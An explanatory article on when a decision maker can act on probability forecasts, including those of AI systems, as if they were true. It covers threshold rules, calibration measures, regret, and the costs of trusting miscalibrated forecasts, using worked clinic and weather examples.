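# When to act on a prediction as if it were true, and what miscalibrated AI forecasts do to decisions

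## From a forecast to an action

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an unknown outcome, such as 0.3 for rain tomorrow or 0.12 for a patient having a particular illness. Weather services have issued these forecasts for decades. Medical risk models compute them from age, blood pressure and test results, and AI systems now attach them to diagnoses, loan applications and their own answers. The person who receives the forecast still has to decide what to do, usually by choosing between distinct options, such as prescribing a drug or not.

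The simplest policy is to treat the stated probability as the true one and choose whatever action would then be best. This raises the questions of when a decision maker can trust the probability in this way and what happens when it is wrong. Answering them requires some terms from decision theory, medicine, meteorology and machine learning.

### Decision problems and best responses

A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a set of possible outcomes, and a utility for each combination of action and outcome. Utility is a number for how good the decision maker considers the result, and a cost is a negative utility. The decision maker must choose an action before learning the outcome. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) also assumes that the action doesn't affect the outcome, only how much the outcome is worth. For example, carrying an umbrella doesn't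 change whether it rains, but it makes rain less unpleasant for the person carrying it.

The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The *best response* to a forecast is the action with the highest expected utility when the forecast is used for those probabilities. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose a walker gets a utility of 1 for matching the umbrella to the weather and 0 for a mismatch. If the forecast probability of rain is 0.2, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 and taking it has 0.2, so the best response is to leave it. Taking it becomes the best response once the forecast rises above 0.5. The cut-off is 0.5 because this walker minds getting wet exactly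 as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. In medicine the two mistakes are rarely equally bad, so the cut-off is usually different.

### The threshold rule

Pauker and Kassirer worked out the general cut-off for doctors in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, retrace the derivation, which needs nothing beyond the four utilities of a treat-or-don't decision. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Then:

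- expected utility of treating = p × U(treat, ill) + (1 − p) × U(treat, well)
- expected utility of not treating = p × U(don't, ill) + (1 − p) × U(don't, well)

Write B for the benefit of treating someone who is ill, which is U(treat, ill) − U(don't, ill). Write H for the harm of treating someone who is well, U(don't, well) − U(treat, well). Subtracting the second line from the first, treatment comes out ahead exactly when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The doctor is indifferent when the two sides are equal, and that happens at

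p* = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H).

This p* is the *decision threshold*. Treating is the best response only when the probability is above it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the utilities can be in any unit.

The threshold can be far from one half. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, quote a set of utilities for colorectal cancer: −100 for a missed cancer, −11 for one caught early, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for a healthy person who avoids the procedure. Then B is 89 and H is 1, so the threshold is 1/90, or just over 1 percent. A doctor with those utilities should act on a forecast of 0.02, even though the patient almost certainly has no cancer.

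Few doctors could credibly fill in all four numbers. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by starting with the probability and working out how large B must be relative to H. A probability p warrants action only if B is at least (1 − p)/p times H. They consider a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and about a 6 percent chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Treatment would be warranted only if failing to treat her were at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it is, so they would wait.

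Meteorologists had the same rule earlier, in a simpler form. In their cost-loss model, protecting against bad weather costs C whether or not the weather turns bad, and going unprotected costs L if it does. At probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so protection pays when p exceeds C/L. In the notation above, H is C and B is L − C, so the threshold reduces to C/L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to Ångström in 1922, while Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier (1955) with showing that the rule minimises long-run expense. The C/L ratios Richardson collects from studies of real users are low, at 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

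Carter also tried the rule on the US National Weather Service's 24-hour rain forecasts for Boston from April to September 1967. For most values of C/L, it cost less than acting on plain rain-or-no-rain forecasts, and less than a strategy that protected more often. Acting on the plain forecasts costs more because they use one threshold, in effect 0.5, for everybody, when the raisin grower and the road authority each need their own.

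The rule minimises average cost over many decisions, but Carter notes that a business with little capital may reasonably protect more often than it would under the rule, to avoid a ruinous run of losses. The rule also assumes that the utilities do not depend on the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. After a first blood clot, for instance, the "disease" is a second clot. A doctor who uses the chance of a second clot both as p and in working out how bad it is to go untreated counts the same risk twice. Their remedy is to take the predisposition as certain and to treat when the untreated risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents.

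### A clinic and its forecasts

Suppose a clinic screens patients for an illness. Treating any patient costs 1 and removes all the harm of the illness if the patient has it. Leaving an ill patient untreated costs 5. This is a cost-loss problem with C = 1 and L = 5, so the threshold is 0.2. The four-utility version gives the same threshold, since B is 4, H is 1, and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

An AI system gives half the patients a forecast of 0.12 and the other half 0.30. For now, let the forecasts be right. Among 1,000 patients the figures are:

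| Forecast | Patients | Actually ill | Observed frequency | Best response | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 500 | 60 | 0.12 | Don't treat | 60 × 5 = 300 |
| 0.30 | 500 | 150 | 0.30 | Treat | 500 × 1 = 500 |

The total cost is 800, or 0.80 per patient. Without the system, the clinic would know only that 21 percent of its patients are ill. Treating everyone would cost 1.00 per patient, and treating no one would cost 0.21 × 5 = 1.05. Treating everyone is the better of the two, so the forecast is worth 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 per patient.

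*Weather Information and Economic Decisions* (Nelson and Winter, 1960) similarly puts dollar values on weather information, on a scale from the base rate alone to a perfect forecast. A perfect forecast would let the clinic treat only the 210 ill patients, at 0.21 per patient, a saving of 0.79. The AI system saves about a quarter as much.

Best response makes 410 errors here, treating 350 healthy people and missing 60 ill ones, whereas treating no one makes only 210. A manager who judged the clinic by its share of correct decisions would tell it to stop treating people, and its costs would rise by almost a third.

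The threshold of 0.20 also comes from this clinic's circumstances, not from the AI system. If the loss from an untreated illness were 20, the threshold would be 0.05, both groups would be above it, and the clinic would treat everyone with or without the forecast. If the loss were 2.5, the threshold would be 0.4 and the clinic would treat no one. The forecasts of 0.12 and 0.30 help only users whose thresholds lie between them.

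### Calibration and its errors

The forecasts in the table are *calibrated*, meaning that the observed frequency in each row matches the forecast. Dawid gives the classic statement of this property in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, which is that events a forecaster assigns a 30 percent probability happen 30 percent of the time in the long run. Because calibration describes groups of cases, it doesn't require that any single patient in the second row have a 30 percent chance of being ill, and it's unclear what that chance would mean for someone who either has the illness or doesn't.

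Miscalibration is a systematic gap between the two columns. Take an invented weather forecaster with a record of 100 days:

| Forecast of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how often the forecaster gives each forecast: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06. The *maximum calibration error* (MCE) is the largest gap, 0.30. Rothblum and Yona credit both measures to Naeini and colleagues (2015). The two measures are far apart here because the worst forecasts are also the rarest.

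Modern AI systems seldom give the same probability twice, so researchers sort the forecasts into bins, say from 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the predicted outcomes occurred. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses binned expected calibration error (ECE) as its main measure and recommends maximum calibration error (MCE) for high-risk applications. Simeone notes that binned ECE depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

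The weather forecaster is also *overconfident*. A 0.1 forecast of rain means 90 percent confidence in a dry day, and a 0.9 forecast means 90 percent confidence in a wet one. The forecaster gave one of these two forecasts on 70 days and was right on 57 of them, or 81 percent. Underconfidence is the reverse, when stated confidence is lower than the share of correct answers.

Overconfidence is easy to confuse with overestimating a risk. If a medical system gives a 30 percent chance of illness to patients of whom 20 percent are ill, it overestimates their risk. But it is underconfident in the sense just defined, because it is 70 percent confident that each patient is well and is right 80 percent of the time.

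Published papers can also get the direction of miscalibration wrong. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports an ECE of 0.341 for a model tested on 160 pregnant women, 23 of whom had the condition, and attributes this to underestimated risk. But most of the error must have come from forecasts that were too high. No group's risk can be underestimated by more than its observed frequency, so with 23 cases in 160, underestimates can add at most 0.14 to the ECE. The model's calibration intercept, which summarizes whether forecasts run high or low overall, was −1.83, and *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) lists negative values as a sign of overestimation.

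### What calibration leaves out

A model can rank patients well by risk and still give inaccurate probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who goes on to have the event than to one who doesn't. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20 percent, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

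The opposite failure is a calibrated forecast that carries no information. Simeone's example is a predictor that gives the base rate in every case. In the clinic, it would forecast 0.21 for every patient, which is perfectly calibrated because 21 percent of them are ill. The best response is to treat everyone, at a cost of 1.00, and the forecast does not improve the decision.

So calibration cannot be the only goal. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasters aim for the greatest sharpness that calibration allows, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. It penalises both miscalibration and lack of information. Giving every patient a forecast of 0.21 scores 0.166, while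 the forecasts of 0.12 and 0.30 score 0.158. Using the two forecasts improves the score only slightly but cuts the clinic's costs by a fifth, because they happen to fall on either side of its threshold.

### Regret

How much a decision maker loses by acting on a forecast depends on what else they could have done. *Regret* is the utility lost compared with the best policy in a stated set. If the clinic ignored its calibrated forecasts and treated everyone, its regret compared with the threshold rule would be 0.20 per patient.

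How well a decision policy appears to do depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Medical statisticians often use only two, treating everyone and treating no one, and call a model clinically harmful if using it does worse than the better of these. Rothblum and Yona compare against every other fixed threshold. *Swap regret* compares against policies that replace each action with one other action everywhere the decision maker chose it. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) is stricter still, because it lets the alternative policy respond differently to each forecast value.

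A second clinic with the same costs shows the difference. Its system forecasts 0.05 and 0.15 for two groups of equal size, and the clinic treats neither. The true frequencies of illness are 0.05 and 0.25. Across both groups, 15 percent of patients are ill, so switching all of them to treatment would not help, and swap regret is zero. Treating only the second group would save 0.25 on each of its members, or 0.125 per patient overall, and that forgone saving is regret under the stricter standard.

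None of these comparisons reveals a better policy for the first clinic, because its forecasts are calibrated. Bairaktari and colleagues state the general result that forecasts are calibrated exactly when best responding to them leaves no swap regret in any decision problem.

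## What a calibrated forecast guarantees the person who acts on it

The clinic with forecasts of 0.12 and 0.30 has only four ways to use them. It can treat everyone, no one, only the patients with a forecast of 0.30, or only those with a forecast of 0.12. The last option would cost 1.25 per patient. The threshold rule picks the option with the lowest cost. When forecasts are calibrated, no policy that relies on the forecast alone does better than best response, whatever the decision maker's utilities.

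### The optimality theorem

Simeone proves this for any number of outcomes and credits the theorem to a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues. The proof is short when there are two outcomes.

1. Take all the cases that have the same forecast q. A policy that uses only the forecast can't tell them apart, so it takes the same action a in all of them.
2. Let r be the share of these cases in which the event happens. The average utility of a is then r × U(a, event) + (1 − r) × U(a, no event).
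3. Calibration means that r = q. So the average utility of a is exactly the expected utility that the decision maker would compute from the forecast, and the best response is by definition the action that makes this largest.

No other action does better at any forecast value, and the overall result is an average over those values, so no other policy does better overall. Randomising between actions doesn't help, because a mixture can't do better than the best action in it.

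Step 2 works because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so only the average risk matters when the same action is applied to a whole group. Suppose the 500 patients with a forecast of 0.12 include 400 younger people, of whom 24 are ill, and 100 older people, of whom 36 are ill. That makes 60 ill patients, and leaving the whole group untreated leads to a loss of 300, just as it would if illness were equally common at every age.

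The proof also shows that the decision maker can predict how well they will do, which Simeone treats as a separate benefit of calibration. The clinic can expect to lose an average of 0.60 on each untreated patient with a forecast of 0.12 and 1.00 on each treated patient, and its actual losses will match. If the system had given the first group a forecast of 0.02, the clinic would still have left them untreated and lost the same average of 0.60 on each, but it would have expected to lose only 0.10.

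### The converse, and two kinds of regret

Conversely, if no decision maker who trusts a forecast has any swap regret, the forecast must be calibrated. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves this by constructing a decision maker whom any miscalibration would hurt. This person names a number between 0 and 1, and their loss is the squared difference between that number and the outcome, as in the Brier score. The best response to a forecast of q is to name q. If the event happens in a share r of those cases, naming r instead would reduce the average loss by (q − r)² per case. For example, if a weather forecaster gives 0.9 on days when it rains 60 percent of the time, naming 0.9 rather than 0.6 adds 0.09 a day to this person's average loss. They have no swap regret only if q equals r at every forecast value that occurs.

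Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, credit the equivalence to a 1999 paper by Foster and Vohra. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart prove it for all bounded utility functions and for a stricter form of regret, calculated separately for each forecast value. They also show that this regret is a calibration error, measured by how much utility is lost in the decision at hand because of gaps between the forecasts and the observed frequencies.

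The converse is true only if the condition holds for every possible decision maker, because a particular one may lose nothing from miscalibration. It also fails for *external regret*, a more lenient measure that compares a policy only with taking one fixed action in every case. In Hu and Wu's counterexample, forecasts are 0.25 in half the cases and 0.75 in the other half, but the event never happens in the first half and always happens in the second.

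Suppose a clinic receives these forecasts and can also prescribe a cheap pill that prevents part of the harm.

| Action | Cost if well | Cost if ill | Best response to forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | below 0.13 |
| Pill | 0.4 | 2.4 | from 0.13 to 0.30 |
| Full treatment | 1 | 1 | above 0.30 |

A clinic that trusts the forecasts gives the pill to the first group and full treatment to the second, at an average cost of 0.70 per patient. Giving everybody the same thing would cost more: 1.00 for full treatment, 1.40 for the pill and 2.50 for no treatment. So the clinic has no external regret. But nobody who gets the pill is ill, and giving them no treatment instead would save 0.40 each. They are half the patients, so the clinic's swap regret is 0.20 per patient.

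Without the pill as an option, the clinic would have no swap regret. Both forecasts would then be above the threshold of 0.2, so the clinic would treat everyone, and its only possible swap, treating no one, would be worse. No decision maker with just two actions has swap regret from these forecasts, which is why the proof of the converse uses one with a whole range of actions.

Calibration does rule out external regret, because always taking the same action is one of the policies that best response beats or equals. A good Brier score doesn't rule it out. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an event that happens half the time and a forecaster who always gives 0 or 1 and is right in 80 percent of cases. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of one half. Suppose someone must bet on every case at 9-to-1 odds, so that a bet on the event wins 0.9 or loses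 0.1, and a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Trusting the forecaster earns an average of 0.30 per bet, but always betting on the event earns 0.40. Trusting the forecaster earns less because each forecast of 0 leads the bettor to risk 0.9 to win 0.1, and those forecasts are wrong a fifth of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues show that every bounded proper scoring rule has this problem (a scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best by giving their true probabilities), so a forecast that beats the base rate on one such rule can still be unsafe for some people to trust.

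### How little a calibrated forecaster needs to know

The modern theory of calibration began in 1982, when Dawid proved a result about a Bayesian who forecasts each day's weather, sees what happens, and updates by the laws of probability. Such a forecaster is certain, by their own probabilities, of being calibrated in the long run. This troubled Dawid, since real forecasters seldom are. A Bayesian with a terrible record would have to dismiss it as bad luck, because correcting future forecasts in light of it would contradict the probabilities they started with. The only way to avoid this problem was to have a set of probabilities that would prove calibrated whatever the weather did, which Dawid thought "doubtful, although not impossible".

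Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no fixed rule for turning the record so far into a forecast can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. In Hu and Wu's simple version of the argument, an opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather makes the day dry whenever the forecast is above 0.5 and makes it rain otherwise. The frequency of rain is then 0 after forecasts above 0.5 and 1 after all others, so it differs from the forecast by at least 0.5 at every value. Real weather doesn't behave like this, but a rule calibrated on every possible sequence would have to be calibrated on this one too.

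Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that forecasters who randomise can come as close to calibration as they like on any sequence of outcomes. Each day the forecaster draws the forecast from a probability distribution that depends on the record so far. The opponent may know the distribution but must choose the weather without seeing the draw.

They later gave a short proof in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011). It treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and the opponent over a fixed number of days, with forecasts limited to multiples of 1/k. If the opponent had to announce a plan first, even a random one, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain from it and round to the nearest multiple. Over enough days, the average squared gap between forecast and frequency would be at most about 1/k. But by the minimax theorem, who announces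 first doesn't matter when both sides can randomise. So there must be a randomised forecasting rule that does equally well without knowing the plan.

A forecaster can use this rule without knowing any meteorology, and calibration alone wouldn't distinguish them from someone who knew the true chance of rain each day. Tougher tests don't help much. The 2011 paper also covers a theorem by Sandroni about tests that end after a finite number of days and nearly always pass a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who randomises suitably can pass any such test with high probability. Foster and Hart (2023) therefore doubt that calibration by itself shows expertise.

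Someone who acts on these uninformed forecasts as if they were true will, in the long run, do at least as well as if they had always taken the best single action, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a general recipe for designing algorithms, called "predict-then-act". The algorithm first makes forecasts that are safe to trust, then chooses the best action given those forecasts.

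Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, applied the idea to games. If two players meet repeatedly and each best responds to calibrated forecasts of the other's moves, their pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria over time. In a correlated equilibrium, it is as if an umpire privately recommended a move to each player and neither could gain by replacing any recommended move with another, which means that neither has swap regret.

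### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem compares best response only with other uses of the same forecast, so it guarantees little when the forecast is uninformative, such as the base rate of 0.21 for every patient. An example in Foster and Vohra's 2011 paper shows that a miscalibrated forecast can be better to trust than a calibrated one. Suppose dry and wet days alternate. A constant 0.5 forecast of rain is calibrated. Forecasts of 0.1 before dry days and 0.9 before wet days are miscalibrated, because it never rains after a forecast of 0.1 and always rains after a forecast of 0.9. But someone who trusts the miscalibrated forecasts and has a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 will make the right choice every day.

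The guarantee also holds only on average, not for each patient. In the group with a forecast of 0.12, leaving the 100 older patients untreated costs 180, while treating them would have cost 100. A system that used age could instead forecast 0.06 for the younger patients and 0.36 for the older ones, and it would also be calibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that two calibrated forecasts can differ for the same case without contradiction, since each describes an average over a different group. So when a 70-year-old hears that her risk is 12 percent, the number is correct for the people the system groups her with but much too low for people her age. A doctor who knows her age has information that the forecast leaves out, and the theorem doesn't imply that the doctor should ignore it.

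Gopalan and Hu also consider a system that is calibrated for patients as a whole but not for those with a particular medical history. If there are few such patients, they barely affect the overall calibration error, yet nobody should trust the system's forecasts for them. One remedy is *multicalibration*, which requires the forecasts to be calibrated within each of many subgroups.

Calibration established on one population may not hold on another. Suppose a hospital in a different town adopts the clinic's system, and a quarter of its patients with a forecast of 0.12 are ill. Treating them would cost 1.00 each, but the hospital trusts the forecast, leaves them untreated, and loses an average of 1.25 each. The same thing can happen within one clinic as its patients change. Foster and Vohra stress in the 2011 paper that calibration concerns agreement between forecasts and past outcomes, and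 that agreement with future outcomes is a stronger property, which they call merging. Dawid thought that people use a statistical system for medical diagnosis only tentatively, and modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality. That is a reason to keep checking calibration after a system goes into use. The theorem also assumes that acting on a forecast doesn't change the outcome.

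The remaining assumption is linearity. Suppose the clinic promises never to leave an age group untreated if more than a quarter of its members are ill. Judging by the forecast of 0.12, the clinic seems to keep this promise, but it breaks it for the older patients. Whether a risk is above some limit isn't a linear function of the risk, so the average of 0.12 can't show whether the clinic keeps its promise. Risk-averse decision makers have a related difficulty, because they care about more than the average result. Simeone considers one who wants the best result they can count on with, say, 90 percent probability. This person needs a well-chosen set of outcomes that contains the true one with 90 percent probability, and can then choose the action whose worst result within that set is best.

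Linearity also matters when the forecast is a quantity. Suppose a system predicts an average of 20 admissions a day for a ward with 25 beds. The ward never overflows if 20 patients arrive every day, but it overflows half the time if 10 and 30 arrive on alternate days. The forecast is right on average in both cases, but the harm from overflowing isn't linear in the number of patients. Noarov and colleagues require utility to be linear in whatever is being forecast. The ward could meet this requirement by asking for a probability for each possible number of admissions, because expected utility is always linear in those probabilities.

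The whole list of probabilities then has to be calibrated jointly. Noarov and colleagues note that the data and computation needed to guarantee this grow exponentially with the length of the list. Kleinberg and colleagues show that calibrating each probability separately isn't enough, because it can still leave some decision makers worse off than if they had always taken the same action.

### Why theorists assume that people trust forecasts

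Few people follow forecasts as faithfully as these theorems assume. Economists and computer scientists make the assumption partly because a forecaster usually doesn't know what the users want. If users act on the forecasts as if they were true, the forecasts' value to each user depends only on the forecasts, the outcomes and that user's utilities. Researchers can then ask whether the forecasts are good enough for all possible users at once, as Kleinberg and colleagues do.

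Noarov and colleagues give another reason, which is that many users are unsophisticated. A commuter choosing a route can't be expected to run a learning algorithm. If the forecasts are good enough to trust, the commuter can get the same kind of guarantee by following them.

Economists who model a principal and an agent, such as an employer and a contractor, usually assume that both start with the same beliefs about the world. Noarov and colleagues describe work by Camara and colleagues (2020) in which both sides rely on calibrated forecasts instead. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) takes a similar approach to games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The second player chooses the best response to calibrated forecasts of what the first will do, and the calibration error limits the second player's swap regret.

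Exact best response is still a strong assumption. It implies that the clinic treats nobody at a forecast of 0.199 and everybody at 0.201. Part of *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) relaxes this assumption by letting people respond smoothly, meaning that a small change in the forecast changes their behaviour only a little.

The main alternative is a decision maker who learns what each forecast value means. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster says 0.4 when the true frequency is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8. Someone who has followed the forecaster for long enough will treat 0.4 as 0.2. Dawid made the same point in 1982, noting that if it rains on 20 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, the user might do best to assume 20 percent. Foster and Hart call a forecast used in this way a "signal". Its numerical value no longer matters, so the forecasts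 could just as well be colours. If dry and wet days alternate, forecasts of 0.1 on dry days and 0.9 on wet days are as good for such a user as perfect ones, while a constant 0.5 is worthless.

Learning takes data, though. Suppose the hospital in the other town wants to know whether 12 percent or 25 percent of its patients with a forecast of 0.12 are ill. Among the first 10 such patients, it would expect about one case at the lower rate and two or three at the higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 50, it would expect 6 or about 12, with chance typically shifting the count by two or three, so it could begin to tell which rate was right. It would need a similar record for every other forecast value, and would have to start again whenever the system or the patients changed. A patient who receives a single forecast about herself has no such record, and has to rely on someone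 else having checked the calibration.

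## What trusting a miscalibrated forecast costs, and how to measure it

Suppose the clinic goes on using its AI system while its patients change. Now 25 percent of those with a forecast of 0.12 are ill, and 60 percent of those with a forecast of 0.30. Treatment still costs 1 and an untreated illness 5, so the threshold is still 0.2. The clinic trusts the forecasts, with these results for 1,000 patients:

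| Forecast | Patients | Actually ill | Observed frequency | Gap | Action | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 500 | 125 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Don't treat | 125 × 5 = 625 |
| 0.30 | 500 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Treat | 500 × 1 = 500 |

The total cost is 1,125, or 1.125 per patient. Treating everyone would cost 1.00 per patient, so the clinic would do better to switch the system off. The clinic couldn't tell this from the forecasts alone, because they imply a cost of only 0.80 per patient.

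All of the harm comes from the smaller error. The forecast of 0.12 is below the threshold of 0.2 and the true rate of 0.25 is above it, so the clinic leaves 500 patients untreated at an average cost of 1.25 each, when treating them would cost 1.00 each. The other forecast is off by more than twice as much, but the clinic treats that group either way because 0.30 and 0.60 are both above the threshold.

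A clinic with a different threshold would be harmed by different errors. Suppose five clinics use this system for patients like these. An untreated illness costs 5 at each, but the cost of treatment varies.

| Cost of treatment | Threshold | Whom the clinic treats if it trusts the forecasts | Whom it should treat | Loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | Everyone | Everyone | 0 |
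| 1.00 | 0.20 | Those with 0.30 | Everyone | 0.125 |
| 1.40 | 0.28 | Those with 0.30 | Those with 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 0.32 | No one | Those with 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3.50 | 0.70 | No one | No one | 0 |

A clinic loses something only if its threshold lies between the forecast and the true rate. The loss then grows with the distance between the true rate and the threshold. At a threshold of 0.24, the first clinic would still be wrong to leave the group with a forecast of 0.12 untreated, but it would lose very little, because at a true rate of 0.25 treating and not treating are almost equally good.

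The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.215 for all five clinics, although three of them lose nothing. Similarly, the forecaster who says 0.4 when the frequency of rain is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8, has an ECE of 0.2. But as Hu and Wu point out, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.5 makes the same choices as they would with the correct numbers.

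### Calibration decision loss

For a single decision task, Hu and Wu therefore measure miscalibration by how much the average payoff would rise if someone recalibrated the forecasts and the decision maker went on trusting them. At the original clinic, recalibration would replace 0.12 with 0.25 and 0.30 with 0.60. The clinic would then treat everyone, which would raise its average payoff by 0.125 per patient.

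*Calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the largest such gain over all decision tasks with any number of actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. Payoffs are limited to this range because doubling every payoff would double the loss. The clinic's costs range from 0 to 5, so dividing them by 5 puts them on this scale and makes the clinic's loss 0.025.

The worst task for these forecasts has a threshold just above 0.30. Suppose the payoff is 1 for treating an ill patient, 0 for missing one, 1 for leaving a healthy patient alone and 0.57 for treating a healthy patient. A clinic with these payoffs that trusts the forecasts treats no one. In the second group, where 60 percent are ill, treating everyone would raise the average payoff from 0.40 to 0.83. That group is half of all patients, so the average loss per patient is 0.214. No other task gives a larger loss, even with more actions, so this is the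 CDL.

That is more than eight times the original clinic's loss on the same scale. CDL is an upper limit on what any user of the forecasts can lose, so it is useful to a forecaster who doesn't know who the users will be. It can be a poor guide to a particular user's loss.

CDL is also the largest swap regret that any decision maker can have from trusting the forecasts. For a particular task, the gain from recalibration can be larger than the swap regret, as it was for the clinic with forecasts of 0.05 and 0.15. But the largest gain across tasks equals the largest swap regret, because in some tasks every forecast value has its own best response.

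### How CDL relates to calibration error

Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

For the upper bound, take a group of cases with forecast q and observed frequency r. Let a be the best response to q and b the best response to r.

1. The loss from trusting the forecast is the advantage of b over a, in expected payoff, when the probability is r.
2. When the probability is q, this advantage is zero or negative, because a is the best response there.
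3. The advantage changes linearly with the probability. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the advantage is between −1 and 1 if the event is certain not to happen, and also if it is certain to happen. Its slope is therefore at most 2.
4. Between q and r, then, the advantage can rise by at most 2 × |q − r|. The average of this over all groups is twice the ECE.

Kleinberg and colleagues give the same kind of bound for external regret, with a 4 in place of the 2 because their payoffs range from −1 to 1.

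The lower bound comes from the decision maker with squared losses. Miscalibration raises their average loss by the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the average gap.

For the clinic's system, the CDL of 0.214 is between ECE² (0.046) and twice the ECE (0.43). The clinic's own loss of 0.025 is below the lower bound, which is possible because the bounds apply only to the loss on the worst task.

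CDL can be close to either end of the range, depending on whether the errors are concentrated or spread out. Suppose a forecaster always gives a probability of 0.99 to an event that always happens. All the error is at one forecast value, so a decision maker with a threshold just above 0.99 loses about 0.01 on every case, and CDL is about as large as the ECE of 0.01. Now suppose a forecaster uses 100 different values, from 0.01 to 1, equally often, and each is 0.01 too high. The ECE is again 0.01, but any one threshold falls between the forecast and the frequency for only one of the 100 values, so the other 99 errors don't change that decision maker's choices. Hu and Wu calculate that the CDL is less than 0.001.

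This difference matters for forecasters who must learn as they go. When an opponent chooses the outcomes, Hu and Wu's algorithm makes the expected CDL over T rounds shrink at least as fast as log T/√T. They cite a 2021 proof by Qiao and Valiant that no algorithm can guarantee that ECE shrinks faster than 1/T^0.472. So over many rounds, forecasts can become safe to trust faster than they can become calibrated as measured by ECE.

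### U-calibration

CDL compares trusting the forecasts with trusting recalibrated ones. But someone deciding whether to use an AI system at all may only want to know whether they would be better off ignoring it. Kleinberg and colleagues define the *U-calibration error* for this purpose. It is the largest external regret that any decision maker with bounded payoffs can have from trusting the forecasts.

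With payoffs between 0 and 1, the clinic's system has a U-calibration error of 0.179. The worst task is again the one with a threshold just above 0.30. A clinic with that threshold treats no one. It would gain 0.179 by treating everyone and 0.214 by treating only the second group. U-calibration error is never larger than CDL, because acting on recalibrated forecasts does at least as well as always taking the same action.

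As the bettor at 9-to-1 odds showed, a low Brier score gives no such protection, because the score is an average over decision makers. Kleinberg and colleagues show that any bounded proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of simpler rules, each of which amounts to the losses of a decision maker with one particular threshold. The Brier score weights every threshold between 0 and 1 equally.

Suppose that bettor's forecaster, who is right 80 percent of the time, also advises a bettor with threshold t. Betting on the event wins 1 − t or loses t, and betting against it wins t or loses 1 − t. Trusting the forecaster earns an average of 0.30 per bet at every threshold. The event happens half the time, so a bettor who ignores the forecasts and always bets on the side with the better odds earns the distance between t and 0.5 per bet, on average. That distance is 0.4 at 9-to-1 odds (t = 0.1) and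 averages 0.25 over all thresholds. Trusting the forecaster therefore earns 0.05 more on average, which equals the forecaster's lead in Brier score over a constant forecast of 0.5. But bettors with thresholds below 0.2 or above 0.8 would earn more by ignoring the forecasts.

U-calibration has the opposite weakness, because its error can be zero even when forecasts are badly miscalibrated. Hu and Wu show that it is zero for the earlier forecasts of 1/4 for events that never happen and 3/4 for events that always do, because nobody would gain by ignoring them. But if someone recalibrated these forecasts, the original clinic could treat only the patients who were ill, which would reduce its cost per patient from 1.00 to 0.50. Before recalibration, the forecasts' ECE and CDL are both 0.25.

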